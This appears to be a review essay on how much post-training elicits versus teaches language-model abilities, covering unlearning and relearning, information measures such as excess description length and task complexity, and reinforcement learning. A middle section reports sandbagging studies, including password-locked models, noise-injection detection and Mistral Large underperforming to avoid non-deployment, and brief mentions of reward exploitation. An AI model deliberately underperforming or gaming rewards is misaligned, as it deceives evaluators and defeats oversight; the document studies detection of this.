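In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and either filtered out biology or suppressed it afterward with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject. They then trained each model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. The model with suppressed knowledge needed 13 million biology tokens, while the filtered models needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was.

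A result in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes it much harder to use a model's relearning speed to decide whether it already knew a subject. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of pretraining. In some models, they also suppressed medicine during pretraining by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical research text each model then needed to match an unfiltered one.

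| Treatment | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering and suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, the model with suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as long to learn medicine as the one with filtering alone. Neither had learned medicine from the removed documents in the ordinary way, so the difference can't come from hidden knowledge of that material. The suppression must have moved the model's parameters to values from which medicine is harder to learn. Slow relearning can therefore be a sign of an obstacle to learning, and a model with some knowledge and a large obstacle might relearn no faster than one with no such knowledge.

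Fast relearning is also ambiguous. The larger filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, which is hardly enough to teach it the medicine that the unfiltered model had learned. It may mostly have learned the style and vocabulary of research papers, which would also improve its predictions. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents full of deliberate errors, the models' scores often went up, perhaps because the documents made them better at guessing.

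Relearning speed is still useful when there is a good control. If a suspect model recovers an ability several times faster than an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the subject, that is convincing evidence that the ability was hidden. The evidence is even more convincing if the ability returns after training on something unrelated. Commercial models usually have no such control, because developers won't pay to pretrain a second copy without virology data just to measure how fast it learns.

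### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A tester who suspects sandbagging has to distinguish an ability the model is holding back from one that nobody has properly elicited. A higher score after better prompts or a little training isn't enough to show sandbagging, because harmless models also improve this way.

#### Adding noise

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a model's parameters. Noise should make an honest model perform worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the cause of the underperformance before it destroys the ability itself, which would raise the score. They tried about 100 noise levels with five random patterns and divided the best score by the score without noise.

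For honest models, this ratio was close to 1 and never above 1.15. For models made to sandbag by a prompt or a password lock, it ranged from about 1.2 to more than 10. A simple classifier based on the ratio distinguished sandbagging models from honest ones with 96% accuracy.

The largest ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. Many of the models had instructions to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, which can push the score far below chance. If noise then makes such a model guess at random, its score might rise from 2.5% to 25%, a ratio of 10, but this would not show that it knows the subject. The results on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems without answer options, are better evidence. A password-locked DeepSeek model had a ratio of 5 on these problems, compared with 1 when it had the password.

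The most interesting case was Mistral Large, because nobody had told it to sandbag. Its instructions were to do its best, but it also came across a note that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It underperformed, and adding noise raised its score by about 50%. When the note warned against doing badly instead, adding noise raised the score by less than 8%. This comparison comes from a single test.

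#### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, set a harder test, described by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which had abilities hidden behind passwords. One of these, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test, and the other, Oak, only on hacking exercises. The other three models were harmless. A second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained.

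In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak, but suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was not harmless.

In one of their mistakes, the testers took inability for unwillingness. A harmless model called Yew was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked much larger than it was. It scored low because it couldn't do any better. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size, found its repeated errors suspicious, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They may have exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for a win, but they were clearly wrong about Yew.

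The probes did better than the testers realised. They gave high deception scores for Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false alarms on a harmless model, and the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the scores. Adding noise was less useful than in the earlier experiments. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well, a difference too small to show whether an individual model was sandbagging.

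Asking the models didn't help either, since the sandbaggers gave incriminating answers no more often than the others. Ordinary models can also falsely admit to sandbagging. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely admitted to it in three answers, and a smaller Llama model did so in six.

### Training the underperformance away

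In the second phase of the game, the testers could also train the models. They took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, fine-tuned the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest score. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that they correctly identified it. They also cleared one of the harmless models, but they lowered their suspicion of Oak. They ended with two of five right.

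They had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. When the researchers did this after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks had not improved Oak's hacking, so unlocking doesn't always spread to other tasks the way it did for Greenblatt and colleagues. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training came from something other than removing the lock.

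Training on a single demonstration removed the underperformance in both sandbagging models, but it also raised some harmless models' scores by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They caution that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag to pursue their own goals.

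This advice requires a good demonstration, which may not exist if the model is better at the task than its testers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests whether worse demonstrations are enough. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the sandbagging model was based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the supervisors were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B.

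Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor recovered nearly all of the model's performance. With a much weaker supervisor, fine-tuning recovered less, but reinforcement learning afterward made up the difference. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problems. This fits the earlier results with password-locked models, where reinforcement learning needed some good attempts to start from. This training was reliable only when the model couldn't distinguish it from ordinary use.

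A gain after one demonstration does not necessarily come from a hidden ability. One of the tests in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe, and training on a single successful game brought most of the models, including harmless ones, close to a perfect score. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could learn from that one game to succeed every time by repeating its moves.

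## Measuring how much information training adds

Training examples differ in how much they teach a model. One game of tic-tac-toe can teach a model to win if it contains every move the model needs. One solved multiplication problem teaches far less, because it answers only one of the thousands of questions a tester might ask. Counting examples ignores this difference, yet the best-known argument that post-training adds little to a model starts from such a count.

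### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

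To test this, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses. Most of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. People compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated the model's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

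Good style could explain much of this success. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task. They graded the answers and used GPT-4o to pick the better response.

| Test | Measure | Tuned on LIMA | Tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
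| School mathematics | Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the copy that got far fewer answers right. Preference results, like those for LIMA, are therefore weak evidence about anything except style.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. Scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the number of examples would multiply the score by about 1.15.

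Lambert makes a similar objection in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert agrees that post-training mostly brings out what the base model already has, but rejects the word "superficial" because the training can greatly improve how well a model reasons. Lambert also admits it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume the model was exposed to it in pretraining.

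A score may keep rising because training is making an existing ability more reliable, not because it is teaching the model anything new. OpenAI's further training of Codex may have had this effect, and one result from Raghavendra and colleagues also suggests it. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's pretraining cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and 32% after fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained none of this news. The model can't have learned the answers from the fine-tuning data, so it must have been guessing better or using something it already knew.

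To distinguish elicitation from teaching, we need to know how much useful information the examples contained, as well as how many there were.

### Excess description length

The pretraining penalty, −log₂ p, provides a unit for this because it gives each correct answer a cost in bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use these costs to define excess description length, or EDL:

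EDL = Σ (loss on each training example before the model trains on it − final test loss)

The final test loss is the trained model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as her, but sending billions of parameters would take many bits. Instead, she sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so that an expected answer takes few bits. They both train their copies on that answer, then repeat these steps for each remaining answer until they have the same trained model.

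Some of the bits Alice sent described details that the trained model still couldn't predict in new examples. EDL uses the final test loss to estimate the number of these bits and subtracts it from the total. The remaining bits help the model with new questions.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples. Both start with a loss of 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four equally likely answers, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 93%.

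- The first model's loss drops to 0.1 as soon as it has trained on one example. That example contributes 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 bits and the other 999 contribute nothing, so EDL is 1.9 bits.
- The second model's loss falls steadily over the whole run. Its average loss is 1.05 bits, or 0.95 more than its final loss, so EDL is about 950 bits.

Testing the two models before and after training would give the same results for both. Their EDLs differ by a factor of 500, which suggests that the first model already had the ability and the second had to learn it.

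#### What the measure counts

If the answers are coin flips, each takes one bit to encode at both the start and the end of training, so EDL is about zero. The model may memorise every flip it sees, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. If memorising makes its predictions worse, EDL can be negative.

A single answer can provide many bits of information. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "no" for a certain question. If the answer is "no", it provides 10 bits and leaves only one possible rule. A yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit on average, but a well-chosen example can provide much more than that. This helps explain how one example can bring out an ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4" or call it a simple addition problem. One example may be enough to show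 which kind of answer the tester wants.

EDL is an average over the whole test, so a gain on rare questions can have little effect on it. If a model learns a rule that lowers its loss by one bit on 2% of questions, its average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. EDL could be low on a broad chemistry test even if the model improved greatly on the few questions about nerve agents, so a tester who cares about those questions should measure them separately.

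The measure also counts bits that the model uses to learn the format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself. Otherwise, a model that learns to begin with "The answer is" would seem to have gained information about the task.

#### Signs of elicitation and teaching

How EDL changes with the amount of data may be more informative than the total. In the run with the sudden drop, EDL is 1.9 bits whether training stops after 10 examples or 1,000, so EDL per example falls from 0.19 bits to 0.0019. In the run with the steady decline, EDL per example rises from about 0.01 bits after 10 examples to 0.95 after 1,000.

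Rising EDL per example makes sense for a skill with many parts. Suppose a model has to see an example from each times table from 1 to 12 before it can multiply reliably. If the examples come in random order, it will need about 37 on average to see all 12 tables. Until then, each new table makes the others more useful. Later examples mostly repeat what the model has learned.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested for these patterns in real models. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large share of its best performance. Reaching a comparable level by teaching took orders of magnitude more information. The patterns held across several model families and across tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

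The tasks labelled as teaching might just be harder, so correlation alone wouldn't show that EDL detects earlier knowledge. Donoway and colleagues describe a more convincing experiment in which researchers taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before training it on the main task. Teaching the skill first changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation, and the main task needed about 10 to 100 times less information. Difficulty can't explain the change, because the main task was the same in both cases.

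#### How the training method changes EDL

EDL depends on how well the training algorithm uses each example. The model whose loss dropped from 2 bits to 0.1 after one example had an EDL of 1.9 bits. If each example had instead removed only 10% of the remaining gap, EDL would be 1.9 + 1.71 + 1.54 and so on, for a total of 19 bits. If each example had removed 1%, EDL would be about 190 bits. The model, the data and the final score are the same in each case, but EDL varies by a factor of 100, as much as the largest reduction in the multiplication experiment.

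Donoway and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and consider it a feature, since some training methods get more out of the same data. They recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. This works for comparing two versions of one model but helps less with a single commercial model, because a tester who measures an EDL of 190 bits can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the learning rate was too low. Relearning speed has a similar weakness.

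The definition also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and its inventors say that extending it to reinforcement learning will take more work.

### Counting trainable parameters

Another way to limit the information a model can absorb is to freeze nearly all its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 letters of plain text, which leaves very little room for a new skill.

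Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reached an even smaller number in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 13 trainable parameters, or 26 bytes, the model solved 91% of the problems. On harder mathematics tests, they recovered 90% of the improvement from training while using a thousandth as many trainable parameters.

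But the number depends heavily on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, Morris and colleagues needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning, unlike a simple reward for correct answers, uses some of the update's capacity to imitate the wording of each solution. Someone who tried only supervised fine-tuning would greatly overestimate how much information the model needed.

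The number of trainable parameters limits EDL, because a small set of parameters can absorb only a limited amount of information. According to Donoway and colleagues, fine-tuning with few trainable parameters falls behind full fine-tuning once EDL reaches around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit for teaching. With a million trainable parameters, the limit would be around 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and more than a million for teaching. They don't yet have a theory that explains these limits.

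### Task complexity

A prompt, a set of examples and a set of trained parameters can each adapt a model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares them by treating each as part of a computer program and measuring the program's length.

A task T consists of the possible inputs, the probability of each one and a rule for scoring answers. For a chosen target score:

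- C(T) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score.
- C(T | model) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it when the program can use the model's parameters.

The difference, C(T) − C(T | model), is the amount of information the model contains about the task. Without a model, a program for solving school mathematics problems would have to interpret English and do arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a model, the program might only need to load it and put a few solved problems before each question. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

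#### How short the programs can be

Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs by adapting models in several ways. They compressed prompts and training examples with the model, so text the model predicted well took few bits. They counted the length of the Python script but not of the standard software libraries it used.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The scripts for prompting and for fine-tuning on a few examples take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits, so at most about 1,500 bits of the program could have been examples or instructions. That seems too little text to teach a model to solve word problems, so part of the gain probably came from getting a base model to answer the question at all. A program of 3,992 bits also raised Olmo3-7B's score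 for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation.

Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, which was roughly 275 times as long as the first program and scored six percentage points higher. Even the longest programs scored only slightly higher than that.

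This partly settles the dispute over LIMA, because both sides could be right. A good score may take only a little information, as Zhou and colleagues argue, even if the best score takes much more, as Raghavendra and colleagues argue. Anyone who claims that post-training is superficial therefore needs to specify which score they mean.

Under the same framework, a model update can contain much less information than its size suggests. Fine-tuning may change all 3 billion parameters of SmolLM3, a small open model. Even if each change took only one bit to store, the update would take 3 billion bits. But the largest training set in the study compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program containing that data could reproduce the update by repeating the training. The update therefore contains at most about a hundredth of those 3 billion bits of information.

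#### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. When Olmo3-7B started from random parameters, none of their methods got it above 1.1% on GSM8K, even with 395,000 training examples. The best method reached 67.6% when it started from the pretrained model. Pretraining made the difference, but these results don't show whether it gave the model the ability or made the ability easier to learn.

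The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, the model could match that score with a far shorter program, and lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits had little effect. The researchers take this as a precise account of what it means for post-training to surface what a model learned in pretraining.

The result doesn't show where the ability came from. If post-training had taught a model school mathematics from scratch, a short prompt would then be enough to elicit that skill too. The post-training data for both Olmo3 and SmolLM3 also included training material for GSM8K and for the study's instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the shorter programs, and ran two further tasks to help separate the effects. Post-training for the Olmo3 family used 45 billion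 tokens, or about 180 gigabytes of text, which is ample for teaching new skills.

#### Only upper bounds

No method can calculate task complexity in general, because no one can check every possible program. Researchers can only find a program that works, which proves that the shortest one is at most that long. A short program is therefore strong evidence that the task is simple, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one.

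For example, the pretrained SmolLM3 model's score on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 50 billion bits, enough to replace all the model's parameters. But if the researchers got the new parameters by fine-tuning on data that compresses to 30 million bits, a program containing the data and the training instructions should be able to recreate them. The real complexity would then probably be less than a thousandth of the measured value.

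The same applies to the study of randomly chosen parameters, which also gives upper bounds. Someone could always find a method that needs fewer.

### Where elicitation ends

None of these measures provides a threshold where elicitation becomes teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose one, so they report only how the score changes with program length.

The patterns in EDL look clearer than they otherwise would because researchers can choose clear-cut cases. Suppose we train three models to translate into Portuguese. One is already fluent in Portuguese, one in Spanish and Italian, and one only in English. Training should add the least information to the first and the most to the last. The model fluent in Spanish and Italian already has much of the grammar and many related words, so its training will be partly elicitation and partly teaching, as most real post-training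 probably is.

A low number of bits doesn't always mean elicitation either. The six-digit combination of a safe takes about 20 bits, and a model that has never seen it has to be taught all of them. The program that got Olmo3-32B to solve school mathematics problems is more than 200 times as long, but it probably taught the model very little. We can distinguish the two cases by how much shorter the program becomes when it can use the model. For the safe, C(T) and C(T | model) are both about 20 bits, so the model contains no information about the combination. For school mathematics, C(T) is presumably enormous and C(T | model) is small.

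That comparison requires C(T), which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they can't estimate well because they would have to find a short program that solves the task without a model. We can often make a reasonable guess. For example, nobody expects a 4,000-bit program to solve word problems on its own. But for an unfamiliar task, a low C(T | model) could mean either that the model is capable or that the task is simple.

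Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same comparison to judge the risk of releasing a model's parameters. If the model contains little information about a dangerous task, releasing it doesn't make the task much easier. This is a sensible test, but program length doesn't measure the work of finding the program. Finding the right values for 13 parameters took a full training run, after which anyone with the model could download the 26 bytes and use them. A developer therefore needs to consider both how hard it would be for the first person to find a short program and how easily others could copy it.

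### Skills that come from computation

Program length also doesn't measure how long the program runs. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a procedure in which a neural network plays against itself and learns from the results is also short. A program containing both might be a much smaller file than a photograph. If it runs long enough on powerful computers, it can produce a player that beats any human.

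By the definition of task complexity, playing Go at a superhuman level is therefore a fairly simple task. C(T) is small even without a model, because the program can build its own model. C(T | model) can't be larger than C(T), since a program doesn't have to use the model it is given. Every language model, including one whose training data included nothing about Go, would then need only a short program to play at this level, but that can't mean they all have a latent ability to play Go.

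The definition also has the odd implication that even the strongest Go network contains no more information about playing well than the short program that produced it, because the information a model contains about a task can't exceed C(T). Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. AlphaZero used no human games, and its rules and training procedure are simple to describe, yet its trained parameters take up megabytes and contain knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy. Standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because it assumes that whoever receives the short program has unlimited computation to work out all the consequences.

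This objection barely weakens the result for Olmo3-32B. Adding a short prompt or fine-tuning on a few examples takes very little computing power compared with pretraining, so the program had no time to develop mathematical ability from scratch. The objection matters much more for long runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and learns from them.

#### Measuring what a limited learner can absorb

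Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computing power into account, which they call epiplexity. Among all programs that can predict a set of data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

length of the program + bits needed to encode the data using its predictions

Epiplexity, the first of these two lengths, measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in the data. The second measures what still looks random to that learner.

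The researchers illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify any one of them. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the result from the starting row.

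| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned a simple repeating pattern | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computing power | High |

All three programs are about the same length, but only rule 54 produced data with a lot for the model to learn. So the length of the program that generates training data is a poor predictor of how much a model will learn from that data.

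The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from Lichess, with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Both versions contained the same games, so by standard information theory they contained the same total information. But predicting the moves from the final position requires more understanding of the game than the easy task of working out the final position from the moves. With enough computing power, the models absorbed more structure when the final position came first.

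A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, which is almost the same calculation as EDL. EDL therefore accounts for computation better than task complexity does. If a model learns gradually from data that a short program generated, EDL will be high, because the model had to do the learning even if a cleverer learner could have deduced everything from the program. Finzi and colleagues found that this area usually ranks datasets in a similar order to a more rigorous estimate but is typically several times larger, so the exact number of bits is not very informative.

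#### When the question already determines the answer

The problem is especially clear in mathematics. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that the answer to a mathematical problem follows from the question. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out 408 from the question "What is 17 × 24?" alone. Training may therefore make the answer much easier for the model to calculate without adding any information about it.

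They tested this with random rewards, which contain no information about which responses are correct. They took a version of OLMo-2 7B from early in mid-training and trained it 16 times on responses written by an earlier version. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by only 4.5 percentage points on average, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. Choosing the best run does use information about the right answers, but only the four bits needed to specify one run out of 16. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have already had most of what it needed, or have developed it through the computation during training.

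Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the highest expected score it can attain through further training with an allowed set of methods, a fixed budget, and limits on the information supplied. Measuring reachability does not require deciding whether the model already had the ability, which may be an advantage for a developer who mainly wants to know what someone else could get the model to do.

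Computation doesn't always create skill, either. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked epiplexity over nine rounds of self-play, in which a language model set tasks and learned to solve them. Epiplexity fluctuated without following the trend in the rewards. The researchers suspect that if the rewards shift between setting and solving tasks while epiplexity stays the same, the system is gaming the rewards instead of improving.

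A better definition of elicitation would limit both the information that training adds and the computing power it uses. Harding and Sharadin already consider computing power. If fine-tuning needs little of it to bring out an ability, they treat that as evidence that the model had the ability before. With both limits, elicitation would include a 4,358-bit program that adds a few examples, but not a short program that spends months playing Go against itself. Someone still has to choose the limits, and even a few percent of the computing power used in pretraining can let a model practise a great deal.

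## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings them out

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts without being shown solutions, so any improvement has to start from something it can already produce. Some researchers conclude that RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable. Others have found tasks on which models seem to gain abilities they didn't have before.

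### Why rewards reweight existing answers

Suppose a developer also applies the KL penalty used in RLHF, with β setting how strict it is. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The model that best balances reward against the penalty gives y a probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because we still have to scale the results so that they add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. An answer that starts at zero stays there.

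Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 408 in 0.1% of attempts, with 398 in 50%, and with other wrong numbers in the rest. The reward is 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. After training, 408 is (0.001/0.5) × exp(1/β) times as likely as 398. It becomes more likely than 398 when exp(1/β) is above 500, or equivalently when β is below about 0.16.

| β | Probability of 408 | Probability of 398 |
|---|---|---|
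| 1 | 0.3% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.2% |

When β is halved from 0.2 to 0.1, the model goes from giving the right answer occasionally to giving it most of the time. On a benchmark this would look like a new skill, although the model was already getting the right answer once in a thousand attempts.

The formula gives the best possible result, which real training may never reach. With eight attempts per problem, the model has only a 0.8% chance of producing 408 at least once and earning a reward. The penalty is also often weak. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) sets β to 0.05, which would let the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of almost 500 million. In practice, the attempts a model happens to make probably limit its training more than the penalty does.

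### Accessible support

Hardly any answer starts at exactly zero, so Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask what a model can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training. They call this set of behaviours its accessible support. Training that makes behaviours within the set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They describe four regimes:

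| Regime | Before training | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model often shows the behaviour, and the training data or preferences cover it | Make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but turns up in a large sample | Make it common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | The behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps | Reach it with help from search, tools or feedback along the way |
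| Unsupported | The behaviour has no probability at all | Nothing, without new information or a different learning process |

The model that answers 408 once in a thousand attempts is a case of tail reweighting. A 20-step proof is an example of a barrier if the model gets each step right only half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so a reward for the finished proof would almost never arrive. If a program checked each step and let the model retry, the model would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Li and Liu argue that reweighting no longer adequately describes such cases, because success depends on how the system generates and keeps partial solutions.

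Training on easier problems can also get a model past a barrier. The same model would complete a five-step proof in about 3% of attempts, often enough for rewards to have an effect. If practice on short proofs raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will complete 12% of the 20-step proofs. Each update reinforces something the model has just produced, but the whole run makes the model able to solve a new class of problems. The reweighting formula doesn't capture this because it treats each problem separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them.

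Li and Liu also reject the common idea that supervised fine-tuning only teaches a model to imitate, while reinforcement learning lets it discover new behaviour. Fine-tuning on solutions from a long search can give a model behaviour it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning with a strict penalty may only amplify behaviour it already had.

The boundary they draw depends on the number of attempts allowed, as they acknowledge. A tester who stops at 256 attempts could report that training created the ability to give a rare answer, while one who continues to 1,024 could report that training elicited it.

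### Evidence that the abilities were already there

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

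Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, since the programming results showed the same trend. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The base model also solved almost all of the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model solved.

They had weaker evidence that the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They measured how well the base model predicted the tokens in each solution on average, and it predicted the trained model's solutions at least as well as most of its own. This test used only two problems, and an average can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model was unlikely to write. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes the whole solution far less likely but raises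 perplexity, the averaged score, by less than 1%.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. That makes sense, because the solutions contained information that the Qwen model's own attempts didn't.

#### Why the trained models solved fewer problems

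The reweighting formula doesn't explain why the trained models fell behind. If training multiplied the odds of every correct answer by the same factor, the chance of success would rise on every problem, so pass@k would rise for every k. But on the problems used for training, Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Real training must also make some correct answers less likely. One likely reason is that a small group of attempts usually misses the rare solutions, so only the common ones get reinforced.

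Adding a KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving far from the base model, didn't help either. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main comparison of algorithms. When they added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests only the trained model could miss things that the base model can do.

#### Reasoning habits and known methods

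Models trained with RLVR often stop to check their work or try another approach. Yue and colleagues also found long, reflective solutions among the base model's attempts at hard problems, which is evidence against some people's view that the training taught models to reflect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gandhi and colleagues, who similarly found checking and backtracking in base models, and Venhoff and colleagues, who conclude that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such habits.

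Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a cleaner test by controlling which methods a small Qwen model knew. They taught it arithmetic on 11 unfamiliar symbols. In half the problems, it had to apply a series of operations to a starting value, and in the other half it had to recover the starting value from the result. One version learned to work forward through the operations, another to work backward, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

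| Methods the model knew | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the model with both methods learned which one suited each problem. Neither of the other models discovered the method it lacked. The backward-only model did get better at using its own method, going from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that method suited, but only when it practised on problems harder than those it had already seen.

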